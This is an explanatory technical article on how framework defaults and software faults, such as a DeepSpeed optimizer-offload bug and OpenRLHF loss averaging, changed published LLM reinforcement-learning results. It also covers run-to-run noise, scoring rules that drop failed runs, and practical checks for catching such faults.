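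Selecting a published method by name does not apply its published settings. In TRL, one option switches GRPO to GSPO's response-level ratio, but the clipping range stays at 0.2. Hugging Face's index of papers lists GSPO's lower limit as 0.0003 and its upper limit as 0.0004, so the default range is hundreds of times as wide. The index's settings for GSPO also replace the default `dapo` loss with the original GRPO averaging. A comparison with GSPO that changed only the ratio would therefore not test the method as published.

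The name GRPO can refer to different settings even within a single example. The instructions in verl's February 2026 *Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO)* include two baselines called GRPO, one with both clipping limits at 0.2 and one with clip-higher. A new method could do better than the first baseline but worse than the second.

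## Which published results have framework faults changed, and how are faults caught?

Unlike a default, which a user can look up, a fault makes the software compute something other than what the settings describe. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, April 2026) traced the weak baselines in a series of papers largely to two such faults. This is the clearest documented case of framework code changing published conclusions. Other cases are smaller or less certain, such as the IPO correction in TRL and the collapses that numerical mismatch may have caused.

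The papers proposed mixed-policy methods, which train a model on its own responses and on expert solutions in a single stage. LUFFY, for example, adds one expert solution to every seven of the model's responses, and HPT switches to supervised training whenever all of the model's responses fail. The papers reported better results than with the standard pipeline of supervised fine-tuning followed by RL.

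### Two faults in supervised training

A fault in DeepSpeed affected runs that kept the Adam optimizer in CPU memory to save GPU memory. The GPU correctly added up the gradients of all the micro-batches, but the code copied the gradient to the CPU only once, after the first micro-batch, so each optimizer update left out the rest of the batch.

Suppose a batch has two micro-batches, whose gradients for one weight are 0.4 and −0.6. The average is −0.1, so the optimizer should raise the weight. With the fault, the optimizer receives only the first gradient, halved to 0.2 as part of the averaging, and lowers the weight.

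A code change in September 2024 introduced the fault. The fault affected any framework that used ZeRO stage 1 or 2 with an offloaded optimizer and several micro-batches, including TRL, OpenRLHF and LLaMA-Factory. The optimizer code does not depend on the loss, so DPO runs with these settings were probably affected too.

The other fault was in OpenRLHF, which averaged the loss within each micro-batch and GPU before averaging the results. This causes the same distortion that can occur in GRPO. The method came from pretraining code, where it causes no distortion because every micro-batch has the same number of tokens. In supervised fine-tuning, responses differ in length, so the distortion affects nearly every step.

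Limozin and colleagues fixed the faults separately and together. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 46,000 mathematics problems with solutions from DeepSeek-R1, using three random seeds for each set-up. The scores are averages over six benchmarks, in percent:

| Supervised fine-tuning with | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenRLHF with both faults | 48.3 | 0.8 |
| OpenRLHF, averaging fixed | 49.1 | 0.9 |
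| OpenRLHF, optimizer fixed | 53.4 | 0.4 |
| OpenRLHF, both fixed | 54.0 | 0.2 |
| verl | 53.8 | 0.1 |

verl does not use DeepSpeed, so its close match with the repaired OpenRLHF is good evidence that the repairs are correct. The optimizer fault accounts for most of the loss. Fixing the averaging added only 0.6 to 0.8 points, which is hard to distinguish from chance with three runs.

The averaging fault made the training loss noisier, while the optimizer fault shifted its level and lowered the gradient norm. Without a correct run for comparison, a user would have had no reason to find either training curve suspicious.

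### The corrected comparison

The optimizer fault affected only the supervised baselines in the published comparisons. The mixed-policy methods used verl, while LUFFY's baseline came from OpenRLHF and ReLIFT's from LLaMA-Factory. Early versions of verl also averaged losses wrongly, so the mixed-policy methods had a fault too. Limozin and colleagues corrected it when they reran LUFFY and ReLIFT.

The table compares the corrected pipeline with the alternatives. The mathematics score averages six benchmarks, and the other score averages three tests of science and general knowledge.

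| Method | Origin of the score | Mathematics | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Corrected, three runs | 52.2 | 52.4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then RL | Corrected, three runs | 57.0 | 59.9 |
| LUFFY | Published | 50.1 | 57.8 |
| LUFFY | Rerun, one run | 46.3 | 58.0 |
| ReLIFT | Rerun, one run | 48.8 | 56.2 |
| Prefix-RFT | Published | 51.8 | 58.4 |
| HPT | Published | 52.7 | 59.0 |
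| SRFT | Published | 53.2 | 62.5 |

The corrected pipeline beats the best rival, SRFT, by 3.8 points in mathematics but trails it by 2.6 on the other tests. The exact lead is uncertain because the scores for SRFT, HPT and Prefix-RFT are published figures rather than reruns. When LUFFY was rerun, it scored 3.8 points below its published result, as much as the lead over SRFT. Still, the original claim that mixed-policy methods beat the standard pipeline in mathematics no longer has good support.

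Prefix-RFT took its baseline from LUFFY, so it has the same problem, but the faults do not explain every weak baseline. SRFT's was weak because its learning rate was one tenth of LUFFY's and its batch was twice as large. When Limozin and colleagues used those settings in correct code, the model scored 48.3 percent, the same as with the two faults, so the settings alone lowered the score as much as the faults did. ReLIFT's developers have not released their exact configuration, and HPT's give few details of their supervised training.

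A shortened version of the corrected pipeline, with 50 RL steps, scored 55.6 percent in mathematics and used about half as much computation as LUFFY. By the same method of counting, the full version, with 500 steps, needs about twice as much as LUFFY.

On Llama 3.1 8B, the corrected pipeline scored 43.7 percent and the best mixed-policy method scored 21.5 percent. Most of that gap probably comes from the separate supervised stage rather than the faults. The Llama base model rarely solves these problems, so LUFFY and ReLIFT began with almost no reward, while the pipeline's RL stage began with about 60 percent of the maximum. Adding a mixed-policy stage after correct supervised training might still help, but none of these studies tested it.

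Limozin and colleagues found the faults in DeepSpeed 0.18.9 and OpenRLHF 0.9.10. In November 2025, verl corrected its averaging. By April 2026, DeepSpeed had merged the optimizer fix and Limozin and colleagues had submitted a fix for OpenRLHF's averaging, but LLaMA-Factory still had the averaging fault. DeepSpeed is a separate package, so someone who updates only the training framework may keep the optimizer fault, which is the more harmful one.

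### A conclusion that survived a change of framework

Before publishing *Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO* in November 2026, Liu, Li and colleagues repeated their main comparison in other software. They studied on-policy distillation (OPD), in which a student model writes responses and learns from the probabilities a teacher model gives to each token. A student with a separately trained teacher generally gained less accuracy per unit of computation than one trained with GRPO.

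They tested this in three set-ups:

| | verl 0.7.0.dev | verl 0.8.0.dev | Tinker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Qwen3.5-9B-Base after supervised training |
| Teachers | Qwen3 with 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters | The same | Qwen3.5-9B |
| Distillation code | The team's own | Built into verl | Tinker |
| Training steps | 200 | 200 | 40 |
| Result | GRPO ahead at every measured budget | GRPO ahead at every measured budget | AIME 2024: GRPO 54.2 percent, distillation 1.3 |

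The older verl set-up estimated the KL divergence between student and teacher over the student's 16 most likely tokens, while the newer one used only the sampled token. Because their results agree, an error in just one of the distillation losses cannot explain them. However, both set-ups share much of verl's other code, so a fault there could have affected both.

The Tinker run provides more independent evidence, but it also used a different model, dataset and learning rate. Distillation collapsed in that run, with nearly 99 percent of test responses reaching the length limit. Unsuitable settings or a fault could explain such a complete failure, but responses had also grown to the limit in verl, so a fault specific to Tinker is less likely. The experiments support the direction of the result in both frameworks, but they do not show that the difference is the same size.

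The choice of teacher mattered more than the framework. When the teacher was a version of the student already trained with GRPO, distillation matched the teacher's mathematics accuracy with as little as one fiftieth of the computation GRPO had needed, not counting the teacher's training.

### How large is ordinary noise?

A change in score is evidence of a fault only if it is larger than the changes that occur without one. *Data Recipes for Agentic Models* (Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) compared three nearly identical RL runs from the OpenThoughts-Agent project. All started from the same 8-billion-parameter model and used the same data and algorithm. Their average scores ranged from 20.2 to 21.8 percent on the benchmarks used during development and from 26.5 to 28.5 percent on the others.

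The three runs are not exact repeats, because one had a different learning rate and another stopped at a different step. But three runs can easily miss the highest and lowest scores that more runs would produce. Scores on single benchmarks also varied more than the averages. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, the three scores ranged from 8.6 to 13.5 percent.

Some of this variation comes from testing rather than training. When Raoof and colleagues tested one checkpoint twice, its score changed by 0.3 to 3.7 points on most benchmarks and by about 11 points on a benchmark with only 50 tasks.

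The computer used for testing can also affect measured accuracy. *Is It RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) compared GRPO with supervised training on a model's own correct answers, using arithmetic puzzles. During testing, the model always chose the most likely token, so sampling added no randomness. Repeating a test on the same machine gave identical text for all 1,396 responses. On a different machine, 6 to 10 percent of the problems switched between right and wrong. Most of these changes cancelled out, but accuracy moved by up to 2.3 points on the main test of 300 problems and up to 5.0 points on a harder test of 200.

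The random seed had a larger effect in one of Chaudhry's GRPO set-ups, where three runs scored 70.0, 75.3 and 77.7 percent. On one set of prompts, GRPO beat supervised training by 10.9 points, well outside this variation. The 2.7-point drop from filtering the supervised data is within it, and Chaudhry does not conclude that filtering hurts.

By these measures, the DeepSpeed and OpenRLHF faults lowered scores by 5.7 points, which is too much to attribute to chance. A fault that lowered them by one point would be very hard to find from final scores.

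### Scores that leave out failed runs

Evaluation software can also change a score after training. Masters and colleagues examined 50 popular repositories for training and testing models, and none shows the number of failed or skipped runs beside the headline score. The audit has 51 entries because one repository handles failures in two ways. In 31 entries, the software drops failures without showing a count, in 11 it includes them in the score, and in nine it records them somewhere else.

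Suppose a model attempts 200 tasks, solves 90 and fails on 90, and the software crashes on the remaining 20. The score is 45 percent if crashes count as failures and 50 percent if the software drops the crashed tasks. A reader who sees only the percentage cannot tell which rule was used. If one method makes the software crash more often, dropping the crashed tasks may also remove the hardest tasks from that method's score.

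The audit found 37 cases in which two programs calculated different success rates, costs or running times from comparable evidence. In one of them, LLaMA 65B scored 63.7 percent on a general knowledge test with one program and 48.8 percent with another, because the programs worded the prompts and extracted answers differently.

Similar choices affect training. For example, verifiers and TRL handle a crashed reward function differently. The audit compares the two libraries' code but does not measure how much this difference changes a trained model.

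Masters and colleagues propose that researchers publish "rollout cards", which contain the full record of each run, the scoring rule and a list of anything the score leaves out. Other researchers could then apply a different rule without generating the responses again. When the team applied different rules to existing results, scores changed by up to 20.9 points and some models changed rank.

### Faults between the environment and the trainer

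Agent training adds another place where data can go wrong, because the environment often runs in a separate program from the trainer. In *Detecting Silent Faults at the Environment–Trainer Boundary in Reinforcement Learning*, Gou and Lu (2026) deliberately introduced errors into the data passing between the two programs. They trained PPO on four simulated control tasks and replaced observations, actions or rewards with zeros or old values, or misreported the end of an episode. Some runs had one wrong value and others had only wrong values.

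The learning curve was a poor way to detect faults. Unless every value was wrong, requiring a minimum improvement in reward caught at most 10 percent of faulty runs, and comparing them with ten correct runs caught at most 21 percent. Even when every value was wrong, requiring a minimum improvement caught fewer than half of the faulty runs.

In the worst cases the curve was misleading. When every reward was replaced by zero, the logged return on the Pendulum task was zero, the best possible score, but the trained policies scored between −1,196 and −1,639.

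Gou and Lu's solution is a step ledger. The environment and the trainer each record what they send and receive, and a program compares the two records step by step. The ledger caught all 585 faulty runs on the three tasks where they used it and raised no false alarms in 81 correct runs. On Pendulum, it added about 3 percent to training time.

The perfect detection rate is unsurprising, because Gou and Lu define these faults as differences between what the two sides sent and received. The ledger cannot detect an error inside the environment or the trainer, so it would have missed the DeepSpeed fault. Most of the introduced faults also did little harm. Of the 728 faulty runs that passed both learning-curve checks, 723 produced policies that scored within the normal range or better. The tasks gave frequent rewards, and faults might do more damage where rewards are rare.

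The experiments did not include language models, but the same idea should work for them. For every response, the rollout engine and the trainer could each record the token IDs, the reward and the mask marking the model's own tokens. Comparing these records should reveal faults such as the shifted mask reported in verl.

### Checks for a new set-up

Several inexpensive tests can catch the faults described so far:

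| Check | Result in a correct set-up | Faults it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Compute PPO's probability ratio before the first update | 1 for every token | Active dropout; different padding or temperature in the two calculations |
| Compare log-probabilities from the rollout engine and the trainer | Small differences | Different tokens or chat templates, outdated weights, low precision |
| Compute the gradient with and without micro-batches | Equal except for rounding | Lost micro-batches, wrong averaging |
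| Train on a small set of solvable problems | Nearly all solved | Wrong masks, misread rewards, collapse |
| Repeat the run in a second framework | Equal within the variation between seeds | Faults in code that the frameworks do not share |
| Repeat the run with several seeds | Similar but not identical scores | Seeds that have no effect, lucky results |

The probability ratio can reveal errors only if the trainer calculates the old and new probabilities separately. Some code reuses the current probabilities as the old ones, so the ratio is always 1. If the old probabilities come from the rollout engine, small deviations from 1 are normal. Checking the ratio also misses any error that both calculations share, as does checking that DPO's first loss is 0.693.

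Comparisons of log-probabilities need a tolerance for rounding differences. Differences above 0.5 were very rare in the dense model that Yu and colleagues tested, so if they are frequent in a dense model, rounding is probably not the only cause. Mixture-of-experts models need a wider tolerance because the two programs may choose different experts.

**The gradient comparison** would have caught both faults behind the weak supervised baselines. It has to use the gradient that the optimizer receives, because in DeepSpeed the gradient on the GPU was correct and only the one passed to the optimizer was wrong. The test batch should contain responses of very different lengths, since the averaging fault has no effect when all lengths are equal. Comparing the weights after one Adam step is less reliable because Adam largely cancels differences in gradient size.

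The same approach works for any option meant only to save memory or time. Limozin and colleagues trained with the optimizer on the GPU and got the same average loss and gradient norms as with the repaired CPU version. Gou and Lu recommend a stricter test for changes such as moving the environment to another process. Repeating a run on the same machine after the change should produce exactly the same weights.

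**Training on a small solvable dataset** tests whether the whole system can learn. Qi and colleagues used this test to show the damage from low precision. It can miss a fault that only slows learning. With the DeepSpeed fault, for example, a model could still learn every problem if each one sometimes appeared in the first micro-batch.

Reading some responses and tracking the share that reach the length limit also helps catch faults. In Chaudhry's first supervised runs, this share rose to 36 percent because the code did not train the model to produce the end token. Chaudhry corrected the code and restarted the runs. Among 49,600 responses, an early version of the answer checker marked 3,326 correct answers as wrong because it rejected common formats such as bold text.

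Repeating a training run in a second framework takes more resources than any other check, and it works only if the two frameworks differ in the part that contains the fault. TRL, OpenRLHF and LLaMA-Factory can all use DeepSpeed, so their results could have agreed and still been wrong. Comparison with verl revealed the problem because verl used a different optimizer implementation. For faults in a formula, such as the one in TRL's KL correction, comparing the code with the published equation takes fewer resources than another training run.

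Running several seeds shows how noisy a result is. Identical results across seeds can indicate a bug, as with the data-shuffling bug in Li's comparison of DPO variants. A larger test set reduces noise. Verma describes a ranking that changed when the test set grew from 36 problems to 500.

Recording exact software versions lets readers check later whether a known fault affected a result, although it does not itself reveal faults. The record has to include dependencies, because readers cannot tell from the TRL version alone whether a paper used the faulty DeepSpeed code. They would also need to know the ZeRO stage, the number of micro-batches and whether the optimizer was on the CPU.
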